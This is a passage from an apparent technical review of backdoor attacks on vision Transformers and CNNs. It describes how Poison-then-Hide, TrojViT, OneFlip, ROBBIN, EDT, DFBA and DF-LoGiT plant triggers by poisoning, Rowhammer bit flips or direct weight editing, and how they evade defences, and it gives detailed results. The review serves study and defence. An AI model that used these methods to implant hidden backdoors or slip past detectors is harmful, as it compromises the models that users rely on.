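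In the first stage, the attacker optimises the trigger, a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. To imitate the victim, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean encoder on the surrogate data. The attacker then adjusts the trigger to minimise two losses, so that the fine-tuned copies give triggered images the target label but the original model doesn't. The resulting trigger has little effect before fine-tuning but should have a strong effect afterwards. The attack was unreliable with one copy, and five copies worked about as well as ten.

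In the second stage, the attacker trains the encoder with four losses:

- The clean loss rewards correct labels on ordinary surrogate images, so the encoder learns the victim's probable task.
- The poison loss rewards the target label on surrogate images with the trigger.
- The distillation loss keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original, so that it remains good at the task it was advertised for.
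- The weight penalty keeps the weights themselves close to the original ones.

The third stage hides the backdoor. The attacker continues training, but replaces the poison loss with one that discourages the target label on triggered images. The attacker keeps the other three losses so that the encoder otherwise changes as little as possible, then releases it as an ordinary pretrained encoder. Like DBIA, this attack is training manipulation, although 5% of the images in the second stage carry a trigger and a false label.

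Jin and colleagues also give a condition under which the backdoor is certain to appear. Let κ be the margin by which the target class beats every other class on a triggered image in one of the simulated models. Let d be the distance between that model's weights and the victim's final weights, and C a bound on how fast the outputs change as the weights move. The victim's model gives the target label whenever

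κ > √2 · C · d

The first stage raises κ, and using several simulated models makes it more likely that one ends up near the victim's. But the condition doesn't explain why clean training revives a behaviour the attacker has just suppressed, and Jin and colleagues say they have not established a mechanism.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50, the attack succeeded more often after fine-tuning on encoders that had learned the victim's task better in the second stage. They suggest that the backdoor then shares features with the clean task, making it harder for fine-tuning to erase. Learning the task isn't enough, though. An earlier attack, Hibernated Backdoor, reached 68% accuracy on the victim's task before release but succeeded on only 12% of triggered images after fine-tuning. The trigger matters too, since random noise, a wave pattern and the latent backdoor's trigger all mostly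 stopped working after fine-tuning.

### Results on ResNets and ViTs

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the original tasks. The victims' tasks were SVHN (photographed house numbers), RESISC and UC Merced (scenes photographed from above) and Camelyon17 (tissue samples with and without tumours). Of the four encoders, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were convolutional and the other two were ViTs. The one called CLIP is a ViT-Base trained on captioned pictures and then on ImageNet labels, and DINOv2 was trained on unlabeled pictures.

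In the first set of tests, the attacker's and the victim's images came from the same dataset but didn't overlap. The victim fine-tuned every layer. The table gives plain attack success rates, averaged over five runs, and compares them with the best result among FAB, Hibernated Backdoor and, except on SVHN, the latent backdoor:

| Encoder | Victim's task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best earlier attack after fine-tuning |
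|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 7.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | RESISC | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17 | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| CLIP | RESISC | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| CLIP | Camelyon17 | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

On CLIP with RESISC, the earlier attacks failed completely. FAB's backdoor worked on almost every image before fine-tuning but on only 2.0% afterwards, which is about the rate expected from a model that ignores the trigger, since RESISC has 45 classes. Poison-then-Hide's lead is also large for ResNet-50 on RESISC, but it shrinks to about 13 points for CLIP on Camelyon17 and nearly disappears for the ResNets on SVHN and Camelyon17. Jin and colleagues ran the earlier attacks themselves and had to adapt FAB from language models, so its original designers might have achieved better results with it.

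The low rates before fine-tuning are weaker evidence of concealment than they seem. The released ResNet-50 classified only 2% of RESISC images correctly, about the same as guessing, so it couldn't yet be expected to give any particular label reliably.

The plain success rate here includes images that already belong to the target class. This inflates it most on Camelyon17, where the target, "no tumour", is one of only two classes. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class only when the trigger is present. On tissue from a hospital that the victim hadn't trained on, the latent backdoor in a ResNet-50 had a plain success rate of 57.0% and a flip rate of 1.9%.

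The difference matters most in the harder tests, where the victim's images differ more from the attacker's. In one of them, the attacker prepared the encoder with RESISC and the victim fine-tuned it on UC Merced. The target in both was "parking lot":

| Encoder | Type | Clean accuracy | Plain success rate | Flip rate | Best earlier flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% | 17.9% |
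| CLIP | ViT | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | ViT | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% | 5.3% |

By the stricter measure, the attack changed the answer for fewer than half of the relevant images on both ViTs, compared with almost nine in ten on the ResNet. On the tissue from the new hospital, ResNet-50 had a plain success rate of 91.9% and a flip rate of 71.8%, while DINOv2 had a plain success rate of 71.5% and a flip rate of 40.5%. CLIP's results also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 66% for its flip rate on UC Merced.

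Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to backdoor than ResNet-50 because its features change more during clean fine-tuning, but their own figures seem to contradict this. After fine-tuning on RESISC, CLIP still classified 85.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, almost as many as before, while ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 29.0%. ImageNet accuracy is only an indirect measure of how much the features change, but a large change should have lowered it. The backdoor may instead have been less firmly embedded in CLIP to begin with.

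### What the attacker has to foresee

DBIA's attacker can use almost any pictures, because the model is already trained for its task and has a class for the target. Poison-then-Hide's attacker has to predict a task the model hasn't been trained for yet, including the class to target, and collect similar images. The amount of data matters less. The attack still succeeded on 55% of triggered images when the attacker had 3,000 house-number images and the victim had about 200 times as many.

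A change in the style of the pictures alone can stop the attack. Jin and colleagues prepared a ResNet-18 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and fine-tuned it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both sets have the same ten classes, and the model reached 99.4% accuracy, but the flip rate was only 0.04%, compared with 45.2% when the victim used house numbers.

The attack can also fail if the victim has the same pictures as the attacker. In one experiment, the attacker put the trigger on 919 images, and the number of correctly labeled originals in the victim's data varied. With none of the originals, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images. With half of them, the success rate averaged about 50% and varied widely between runs, and with all of them it was zero. Because the trigger was the same throughout, this also suggests that it needs the altered weights and can't fool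 just any fine-tuned model.

A victim who finds the backdoor after fine-tuning may not remove it with one repair. On ResNet-50, pruning the least active neurons cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 93% to 62%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on clean images to recover accuracy raised the success rate again, to 48%. CLIP-Inspector, a detector for CLIP models, flagged all five backdoored CLIP encoders in the test, and its repair lowered the success rate to 2.2% while keeping clean accuracy at 95.1%.

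## TrojViT: a backdoor made by flipping stored bits

DBIA's attacker changes up to 5.9% of a ViT's weights before releasing the model. TrojViT needs to change only about 200 of 22 million weights, and in principle the attacker can do this while the model is running. In *TrojViT*, Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022) assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and weights but has none of its training data, which they consider the usual situation. They used 384 randomly chosen test images instead.

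The attack changes a running model using Rowhammer, the memory fault that the Targeted Bit Trojan also uses to flip stored bits. Flipping bits in the model's weights changes the running model but leaves the file on disk unchanged.

### Choosing the patches

The attacker first decides which patches will carry the trigger. Let L(f(x), t) be the loss for the target class t, and xᵢⱼ the j-th pixel value in patch i. The patch's score is

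Gᵢ = Σⱼ |∂L(f(x), t) / ∂xᵢⱼ|

Each term measures how strongly a small change in one pixel value affects the loss, so a high score means the patch strongly influences the target class. The attacker picks the patches with the highest scores. For the small DeiT on ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues used nine patches, or 4.6% of the image.

The chosen patches don't have to be next to each other. In one comparison, a trigger placed in a single block succeeded on 89.6% of images when the block was in one position and 94.7% when it was in another, while a trigger spread over the highest-scoring patches succeeded on 99.9%.

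### A trigger with two aims

The attacker then adds a pattern P to the chosen patches, which gives the altered image T(x). P starts at zero, and the attacker adjusts it to minimise

L(f(T(x)), t) − λ Σₗ log Aₗ

where Aₗ is the attention that the chosen patches receive in layer l, added up over all tokens and attention heads. The left-hand term rewards the target class, and the right-hand term rewards attention to the trigger. BadViT's loss contains only an attention term.

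The two terms can pull the trigger in opposite directions. Let g be the gradient of the target term and h the gradient of the attention term. When g · h is negative, the attacker replaces h with

h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

which removes the part of h that works against g and keeps the rest.

Both terms help. Without the attention term (λ = 0), the finished backdoor succeeded on 96.84% of images and clean accuracy was 77.49%. With λ = 1, these figures rose to 99.98% and 79.23%.

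Because the trigger is optimised for the target class, it also works to some extent on a clean model. On the small DeiT, it sent 31.23% of images to the target class before Zheng and colleagues changed any weights. BadViT's trigger did this for at most 0.02% of images. Changing the weights therefore added about 69 percentage points to TrojViT's success rate.

### Dropping weights that hardly move

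Next, the attacker looks for a small set of weights whose change makes the trigger reliable. This search runs on the attacker's own copy of the model:

1. Select candidate weights from the last attention layer and the classification layer, and freeze all the others.
2. Adjust the candidates to lower L(f(x), y) + L(f(T(x)), t), the usual backdoor objective with equal weight on clean and triggered images. If the two gradients conflict, correct them as before.
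3. Compare each candidate's new value with its previous one. If it moved by less than a threshold e, drop it from the set.
4. Repeat with the remaining candidates.

A dropped weight keeps its original value in the victim's model, so the attacker doesn't have to flip any of its bits. TrojViT drops weights that hardly change, on the assumption that they contribute little to the backdoor. The remaining candidates can also make up for their absence in later rounds.

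However, the size of a change to a weight only roughly predicts how many bit flips it needs. In the usual 8-bit format, raising a weight from 63 to 64 flips seven bits (00111111 becomes 01000000), while raising it from 0 to 64 flips only one.

### Results

Zheng and colleagues tried several thresholds on the small DeiT, which had a clean accuracy of 79.47% on ImageNet before the attack:

| Threshold e | Weights changed | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
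|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 384 | 1,650 | 79.23% | 99.98% |
| 0.0005 | 213 | 880 | 79.19% | 99.96% |
| 0.001 | 180 | 762 | 79.16% | 99.93% |
| 0.002 | 145 | 620 | 79.14% | 99.86% |
| 0.003 | 84 | 345 | 79.12% | 99.64% |

The main result uses a threshold of 0.0005, which changes 213 weights by flipping 880 bits. The highest threshold cuts the number of flips to 345 and keeps the success rate and clean accuracy within half a point of their values when nothing is dropped.

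The paper describes this result as 345 bit flips "out of 22 millions", where 22 million is the number of weights in the small DeiT. Zheng and colleagues stored each weight in 8 bits, so the model has about 176 million bits, and 345 flips change about two in every million.

The attack also worked on four other models:

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success before any flips | Success after | Bits flipped |
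|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, tiny | 71.58% | 71.21% | 38.98% | 99.94% | 542 |
| DeiT, small | 79.47% | 79.19% | 31.23% | 99.96% | 880 |
| DeiT, base | 81.87% | 81.22% | 6.12% | 98.98% | 1,190 |
| ViT-Base | 84.07% | 83.53% | 6.67% | 98.82% | 1,250 |
| Swin, base | 83.45% | 82.75% | 6.82% | 98.72% | 1,010 |

Larger models needed more flips, but the number grew much more slowly than model size. The base DeiT has about four times as many weights as the small one but needed only 35% more flips.

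Zheng and colleagues also ran older attacks on the small DeiT. The Targeted Bit Trojan, which Rakin and colleagues designed for convolutional networks, flipped 1,650 bits, succeeded on 94.69% of images and lowered clean accuracy to 68.96%. DBIA changed about 440,000 weights, which Zheng and colleagues say is more than 10,000 times as many as TrojViT changed, but their figures give a ratio of about 2,000.

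### An untrusted host or a dishonest developer

The paper describes two possible attackers. One is an untrusted service provider that runs the victim's ViT and flips bits in its memory. The other is a dishonest developer who makes a backdoored ViT and uploads it to a model-sharing site.

The accuracy and success rates apply most directly to the developer, who can save the edited weights to a file so that users run the same kind of altered model that Zheng and colleagues tested. But the developer gains little from the low number of flips, because writing a million new weights to a file is as easy as writing 200. Zheng and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a user fine-tunes the altered model, since they fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 models only before the attack. A user who attaches a new classification layer would discard every edited weight in the old one.

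The number of flips matters to the host if they have to come from a memory fault. Zheng and colleagues assume that Rowhammer can produce the flips they need. They ran their experiments on a single graphics card and report no flips in real memory, so their results show what the altered weights do but not whether an attacker could alter them with Rowhammer.

It is also unclear why a host would need Rowhammer, since a host that controls the machine can overwrite the weights directly. Rowhammer is more useful to another customer who runs a program on the same machine but has no permission to change the model. Later papers on bit-flip attacks assume this kind of attacker.

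How to classify TrojViT also depends on who the attacker is. If someone overwrites weights in a running model, the attack is clearly parameter editing. If the developer is the attacker, it is closer to DBIA, because it amounts to a short training run on triggered images that updates only a few weights. TrojViT still fits best under parameter editing, since its search produces a list of specific weights to overwrite.

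### Splitting the critical matrix

As a defence, Zheng and colleagues propose splitting the weight matrix of the classification layer into several matrices and storing those instead. If the defender replaces the original matrix W with A and B, where W = AB, changing one entry of A changes a whole row of W, and changing one entry of B changes a whole column, so the attacker can no longer adjust a single weight of W without affecting others.

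They tested this on four models:

| Model | Success without defence | Success with defence | Weights changed without defence | Weights changed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, tiny | 99.94% | 69.26% | 130 | 266 |
| DeiT, small | 99.96% | 75.31% | 213 | 320 |
| DeiT, base | 98.98% | 76.25% | 280 | 372 |
| ViT-Base | 98.82% | 77.13% | 292 | 380 |

The effect is modest, because the attack still succeeded on roughly 70% to 80% of images. The number of weights the attacker has to change doubled only for the tiny DeiT and rose by 30% to 50% for the other models, although Zheng and colleagues write that the defence doubles it. They don't report how the split affects clean accuracy. The defence also can't stop a dishonest developer, who decides how to store the weights.

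### Why hundreds of flips are hard to achieve

An attacker can flip only some bits with Rowhammer. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and the vulnerable cells differ from one memory module to the next. The attacker therefore has to get each target bit stored in a vulnerable cell.

Computers manage memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. If vulnerable cells were scattered at random, a given bit position would be vulnerable in about one page in 2,000, and two given positions would both be vulnerable in about one in 4 million. Roy and colleagues examined about 262,000 pages on each memory module. Among that many pages, the attacker could expect to find about 130 suitable for one flip, but probably none suitable for two.

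TrojViT needs many flips close together. With 8-bit weights, the classification layer of the small DeiT fills about 94 pages, so 880 flips in this layer would average nine per page. They may be packed even more tightly, because the search started with 384 weights, exactly the number that connect the small DeiT's class token to one output class. If it used those weights, they would all fit in one or two pages.

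Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, make the same criticism of earlier bit-flip attacks on ViTs with low-precision weights. They write that these attacks are infeasible with Rowhammer in practice because they need too many flips and place them less than 4 kilobytes apart. Their attack, Flip-S, changes scale factors. A model with 8-bit weights stores each weight as an integer and multiplies a group of integers by a shared scale factor, so flipping one bit of that factor changes every weight in the group. Flip-S also keeps its flips at least 4 kilobytes apart. With 50 flips, it succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images for each of the five ViT architectures tested.

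### One flipped bit

Li, Meng and colleagues report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (USENIX Security 2025) that flipping one bit can be enough to insert a backdoor, which would avoid the problem of matching several bits at once. Their attack, OneFlip, works on models with 32-bit weights. They tested it on ViT-Base with ImageNet and on several convolutional networks.

A 32-bit weight consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction, so flipping one exponent bit can change the weight a lot. Flipping the highest exponent bit would turn 0.75 into about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and ruin the model. OneFlip instead searches the classification layer for small positive weights that would rise to between 1 and 2 if a lower exponent bit were flipped. In an example that Li and colleagues published with their code, a weight in a ResNet-18 rises from about 0.107 to 1.71. The model's clean accuracy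 falls from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the backdoor works on every triggered image.

The attacker then optimises a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding into this weight. If the neuron's output rises to 10 and the weight is now 1.5, the neuron adds 15 to the target class's score, which is usually enough to decide the label. OneFlip works in the opposite order from TrojViT, which optimises its trigger first and then searches for weights to change.

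On ViT-Base, the attack succeeded on 99.33% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.003 points from 81.07%. The trigger alone succeeded on 0.65% of images and the flip alone on 0.11%, so the backdoor depends on both. Li and colleagues found 57,574 weights with a suitable bit pattern in the ViT's classification layer, including at least 30 for each of the 1,000 classes.

The success rate covers only combinations of weight and trigger that had already worked on all of the attacker's sample images. A real attacker could select combinations in the same way, so this doesn't make the result unrealistic. The search for ImageNet took 72 hours, although an attacker who needs only one target class could probably finish sooner.

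OneFlip's attacker needs the model's architecture and weights, 1,024 clean images and a program running on the victim's machine. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Li and colleagues also worked with real memory, and they found 22,918 vulnerable cells on two machines with desktop processors, one with DDR3 memory and one with the newer DDR4. But they don't report separate success rates for models altered in real memory. Their averages cover so many different weights that the flips were probably made in software, and their released code covers only the software stage.

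Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because many companies keep their models secret and an attacker may struggle to get a program onto the right machine. Secrecy protects ViTs less, since many users run public checkpoints. Error-correcting memory also makes the attack harder, but Li and colleagues note that most consumer computers don't have it.

*TrojViT* and *OneFlip* attacked models with different weight formats, so their flip counts aren't directly comparable. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) makes the comparison easier by extending the one-bit approach to models with low-precision weights like those TrojViT attacked.

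Flipping only a few bits can still break a model. In *Hammering the Diagnosis*, Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025) flipped selected bits, in software, in models for medical images. The small DeiT's accuracy fell from 91.28% to 10.31%, which any user would notice. For another model, they report that the flipped bits included the exponent's highest bit. If they also flipped it in the DeiT, that could explain the drop.

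### What happens on real hardware

Real memory faults also flip bits that the attacker didn't choose. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on three DDR4 modules, using two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the smaller network, ResNet-20, it worked well on the module with the fewest vulnerable cells. On the other two modules, its success rate was 83.2% and 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 77.7% and 64.2%. With the larger VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from 93% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. Roy and colleagues chose the fault conditions for their own attack, so OneFlip might do better under others, but its reported 0.003-point loss on ViT-Base doesn't account for this damage.

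Their attack, ROBBIN, first records which bits flip on a particular module, then chooses where to place parts of the model so that all the flips, including the unintended ones, together produce a backdoor. It succeeded on about 90% of triggered images for both networks on all three modules. Clean accuracy on ResNet-20 was about 85%, still about five points below the original.

Part of ROBBIN's success comes from its trigger. When Roy and colleagues kept ResNet-20's weights out of vulnerable memory pages, leaving only the trigger, the success rate fell from 95% to 62% for the 8-bit version and from 90% to 49% for the 32-bit version. Doing this is also a possible defence, but vulnerable pages made up between 7% and 61% of the memory examined, so it could waste a lot of memory. Roy and colleagues leave Transformers to future work.

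The attack also depends on which memory holds the weights. A separate graphics card usually copies them into its own memory, where faults in the computer's main memory can't reach them. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, therefore attacked a computer whose processor and built-in graphics chip share the same memory. Across three convolutional networks, each tested with 8-bit and 32-bit weights, the attack succeeded on an average of 88.9% of triggered images, with an average clean accuracy of 86.3%. The attacker also had to pause the victim's program twice, at precise moments while it was loading the model. Other researchers have flipped bits in the memory of separate graphics cards, but *BridgeHammer* notes that graphics software hides where each weight is stored, making particular weights hard to target.

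## EDT and DF-LoGiT: editing a model without training data

DBIA's attacker fine-tunes the model on surrogate images, and TrojViT's attacker uses a few hundred test images to choose which weights to change. EDT needs no training and only one image, because it adds a small lookup table to the model. DF-LoGiT needs no images and replaces some of a ViT's existing weights with values calculated from the model itself.

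### How EDT swaps one image for another

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, consider an attacker who can download a large pretrained model but has neither its training data nor the computing power to train it. Their attack, EDT, places a lookup table between the layer that turns patches into tokens and the rest of the model. Each entry in the table has three parts:

- the key, which is the token that the trigger patch produces
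- the location, which is the patch where the trigger has to appear
- the value, which is the full set of tokens for a picture of the target class

For every image, the altered model compares the token at the stored location with the key. If the two are similar enough, it replaces all of the image's tokens with the stored ones. The comparison is reliable because this early layer turns identical patches into identical tokens, whatever the rest of the image shows.

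In most of the experiments, the trigger is a plain grey square in the bottom right corner and the stored picture shows a cat. If someone puts the square on a photograph of a lorry, the later layers receive the cat picture's tokens instead of the lorry's. The attack works as long as the model recognises the cat picture, which the attacker can check in advance. It doesn't depend on any weakness in attention, and it also works on convolutional networks.

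### EDT's results

EDT succeeded on 100% of triggered images in every classification test. The tests included CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, in one version built on a ViT and another built on a ResNet-50. Clean accuracy depended on the colour of the trigger:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy with grey trigger | Accuracy with white trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 98.60% | 98.60% | 97.92% |
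| ViT, GTSRB | 93.38% | 93.38% | 91.50% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 80.31% | 80.31% | 79.09% |
| CLIP with ViT, ImageNet | 63.05% | 63.05% | 63.05% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59.51% | 59.51% | 58.14% |

The white trigger lowers accuracy because some ordinary pictures have a white bottom right corner, which activates the backdoor by accident. Few have a corner that matches the grey trigger.

The same method works on models that don't classify. BLIP, a captioning model, described triggered pictures as "a cat laying on a couch", while its scores on ordinary pictures stayed the same. A version of Stable Diffusion that generates variations of a picture produced cats when given triggered pictures. An attacker can also store several triggers at once. On ImageNet, three triggers of different colours each worked every time.

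Guo and colleagues list 0.00 hours of training for EDT and 19.47 hours for fine-tuning a ViT on poisoned ImageNet pictures. They don't give a more exact time, but making an entry only requires running the first layer on the trigger and one picture.

### A part the model should not have

EDT leaves all the original weights unchanged, so it is only loosely a form of parameter editing. It adds a lookup table and a step that replaces one image's tokens with another's. A standard ViT has neither, so anyone who compares the model's structure with the published design can find the additions. Ordinary ViT code also doesn't support the table, so the attacker has to persuade users to run modified code or offer the model as an online service, where users can't see its structure.

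Guo and colleagues respond by giving the table a legitimate purpose. The attacker adds entries that replace the tokens of a hand-drawn sketch with those of a matching photograph, then advertises the model as better at recognising sketches. On part of a sketch version of ImageNet, this raised ViT's accuracy from 41.65% to 50.29% and CLIP's from 44.59% to 45.57%. Guo and colleagues don't report whether the test sketches differed from the stored ones. If they overlapped, some of the improvement could come from the table correcting pictures it already contained.

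### DFBA: one neuron in each layer

An attack that changes only existing weights avoids this problem, because the model keeps its normal structure. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack, DFBA, for fully connected and convolutional networks. DFBA modifies one neuron in each layer so that together they form a path from the image to the classification layer.

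The first-layer neuron works as a switch that responds only to pixels in the trigger area. The attacker calculates the trigger from this neuron's weights, setting each pixel to its lowest or highest possible value, whichever raises the neuron's input. No other pattern can activate the neuron more strongly. The later neurons on the path amplify its output, and the classification layer uses the result to raise the target class's score and lower all the others.

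Let wₙ be the switch's weight for pixel n, xₙ the pixel's value in some image, δₙ its value in the trigger, and λ the switch's output for a perfect trigger. The image activates the switch only if

Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)| < λ

with the sum running over the trigger area. A small λ therefore means that only a near-copy of the trigger works. If pixels were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a 4 by 4 trigger with λ = 1 and weights of at least 1 would appear by accident at most about three times in a billion. Pixels in real pictures aren't independent, but accidents were still rare in the experiments. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, with about 185,000 tests on clean images, the switch came on once.

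DFBA succeeded on every triggered image in all ten combinations. It lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on the smaller datasets and by about 2.6 points on ImageNet (from 76.13% to 73.51% for a ResNet-50). No clean ImageNet picture activated the switch, so the loss must come from diverting neurons from their normal function. Editing a ResNet-101 took 0.07 seconds on a graphics card.

### What Cao and colleagues prove

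The proofs compare the backdoored model with a clean model in which the neurons on the path have been removed. If an image doesn't activate the switch, both models give the same output. Cao and colleagues draw three conclusions, all on the condition that none of the defender's images activates the switch:

- A detector that uses only the model's outputs on those images reaches the same verdict on both models.
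- So does a detector that uses only how the outputs change with small changes to the images.
- Fine-tuning on those images leaves the path unchanged, because its neurons output zero and receive no gradient.

These results are narrower than the paper's phrase "provably undetectable" suggests. Neural Cleanse, for example, alters images while it searches for a trigger, so the condition has to hold for the altered images too. The fine-tuning proof assumes that only the loss changes the weights. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would still weaken the path.

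The proofs also don't cover a defender who inspects the neurons. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes neurons that stay off for every clean image. Cao and colleagues therefore offer a variant in which clean images activate the backdoor path weakly and triggered images activate it strongly. It evaded all six defences they tried on handwritten digits, but it violates the condition the proofs depend on.

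Cao and colleagues tested no Transformers and name them as future work. Their proofs don't cover ViTs either, because they rely on ReLU, a function that turns every negative input into zero. ViTs normally use GELU, which gives small non-zero outputs for many negative inputs, and their attention layers mix information from all the patches.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DF-LoGiT*, tried to transfer DFBA to the small DeiT. The model's accuracy fell from 79.83% to 2.12%, and the attack never succeeded. The trigger's signal did not reach the class token, which remained almost indistinguishable between clean and triggered images. This shows only that one direct translation of DFBA fails, and the researchers who tested it had a competing method. However, they got similar results with other choices of neuron and amplification.

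### How DF-LoGiT combines several small triggers

DF-LoGiT uses attention to carry the signal to the class token. The trigger consists of up to three patterns, each filling one patch at a fixed position, and each pattern has its own attention head in the model's first layer. As in DFBA, the attacker calculates the patterns from the weights, but here the aim is to make a particular number in the patch's key large. The edited head then makes the class token attend strongly to the pattern and records the pattern's presence in a number inside the class token.

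A single neuron in the same layer combines these records. Let sᵢ be 1 if pattern i is in the image and 0 if it isn't. In the main version, the neuron activates the backdoor when

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≥ 2

so any two of the three patterns are enough, but one alone should do nothing. Shen and colleagues call this an m-of-n trigger, here with m = 2 and n = 3.

The neuron's output then has to reach the last layer largely unchanged. Each layer of a ViT adds its results to the existing tokens, so a number in a token stays the same if no layer adds to it. Shen and colleagues reserve one number in the class token for the signal and edit the middle layers to add almost nothing to it. In the last layer, another edited neuron takes this number as input and, if it is high, shifts the class token in the direction that raises the target class's score.

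Shen and colleagues disabled each part in turn to check that it was necessary. Without the neuron that combines the records, the success rate with two patterns fell from about 98% to 0.01%. Without the protection in the middle layers, it fell to 68%, and the model also assigned 32% of images with fewer than two patterns to the target class. Changing only the direction of the final shift moved the attack to a different target class, with the same patterns and almost the same success rate.

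### The guarantee and its assumptions

Shen and colleagues prove that each pattern leaves a clear record in the class token. If O is the number that records one pattern, then

O(with the pattern) − O(without it) ≥ Δ

for some Δ above zero. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The class token's query and all the keys have limited length.
- In ordinary patches, the chosen key number almost always stays between −τ and τ.
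- In the pattern's patch, it is at least κ, and κ is larger than τ.

The proof first finds the lowest possible attention that the class token gives to the pattern. If the pattern's score is at least Γ higher than every other token's, its attention weight is at least

A = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Γ))

where T is the number of tokens, so A approaches 1 as the gap grows. The guaranteed difference Δ is then proportional to

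Aκ − (2 − A)τ

so κ > τ is not enough by itself. If the pattern gets only half of the attention, κ has to be more than three times τ. The attacker can raise A by amplifying the scores further, provided that the relevant number in the class token's query is positive. That number is the same for every image in the first layer, so the attacker can read it from the model.

The value of τ is harder to know because it depends on real images, and this attacker has none. Shen and colleagues checked the result afterwards on ImageNet images and found a difference of at least 3.31 in 99.9% of cases. That supports the assumptions for ImageNet, but an attacker without images would have to rely on them without testing them.

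They also show that the signal passes through the middle layers unchanged if those layers add exactly zero to the reserved number. The actual edits meet this condition only approximately because they leave small weights in those layers, partly to keep the edited matrices from looking unusual. In the experiments, the signal still stayed clearly separated through all the layers. Unlike Cao and colleagues' results, these proofs cover only whether the backdoor works, not whether a defender can find it or how much clean accuracy the model loses.

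### DF-LoGiT's results

With a single pattern as the trigger, the results on ImageNet were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, tiny | 72.13% | 70.93% | 99.85% | 3.62 ms |
| DeiT, small | 79.83% | 79.36% | 100% | 3.26 ms |
| ViT-Base | 80.99% | 79.67% | 100% | 2.70 ms |

Shen and colleagues tested the two-of-three version only on the small DeiT, where editing took 44 milliseconds and lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 78.88%. The three pairs of patterns sent 95.10%, 99.79% and 100% of images to the target class, and all three patterns together sent 100%. A single pattern, which is not meant to trigger the backdoor, sent at most 0.47%.

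The spare pattern helps against Subramanya and colleagues' masking defence. With two patterns in the image, the defence cut the success rate from 98.3% to 14.4%, because its black square usually covered one of them. With three, the attack still succeeded 98.8% of the time, because covering one left two visible.

PatchDrop, Doan and colleagues' method of removing random squares, did worse than random flagging. It flagged 9% of clean images, 6% of images with two patterns and none of those with three. PatchDrop flags images whose answers change easily, but the backdoor makes the model's answer more stable than usual.

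The attack also survived Fine-Pruning, with success rates of 92.5% for two patterns and 100% for three. But the fine-tuning was mild, with one pass over about 15 ImageNet pictures per class. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the attack survives when a user adapts the model to a new task, which would involve replacing the classification layer. The final edit shifts the class token towards a class in the old layer, so after the replacement the shift might no longer lead to any particular label.

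### A proof about detection that includes ViTs

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a result about detection for ViTs. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, edits the fully connected layers at the end of a network. It adds random noise to some weights and hides a weak signal in the noise, along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates.

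They prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish this model from one with only the noise, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that Sparse PCA detection, the general problem of finding such a direction in random data, is as hard as researchers believe, and that the noise alone doesn't change the original model's predictions. The guarantee is asymptotic. A detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof gives no exact figure for a particular ViT.

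On a small ViT trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images. It isn't data-free, because Choudhary and colleagues optimise the trigger on clean sample images. A user with the original weights could see that someone had changed them, but couldn't efficiently tell whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise.

### The attacker still needs write access

By 2026, an attacker could put a backdoor into a ViT without any images or training. DF-LoGiT's edits take milliseconds on one consumer graphics card, so neither data nor computing power is a serious obstacle for someone who already has the checkpoint.

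The attacker still has to change weights that someone else will use. Editing a downloaded copy of a public checkpoint doesn't change the original, so the attacker must either publish the altered copy and get people to choose it, or gain control of the account that publishes the original. Flipping bits in memory avoids changing the file but requires access to the machine that runs the model.

Shen and colleagues recommend checking where a checkpoint comes from and whether anyone has altered it. If the original publisher provides a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, a user can detect even a one-bit change without knowing anything about backdoors. The check doesn't help if the publisher inserted the backdoor before calculating the hash.

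## How many published attacks are data poisoning

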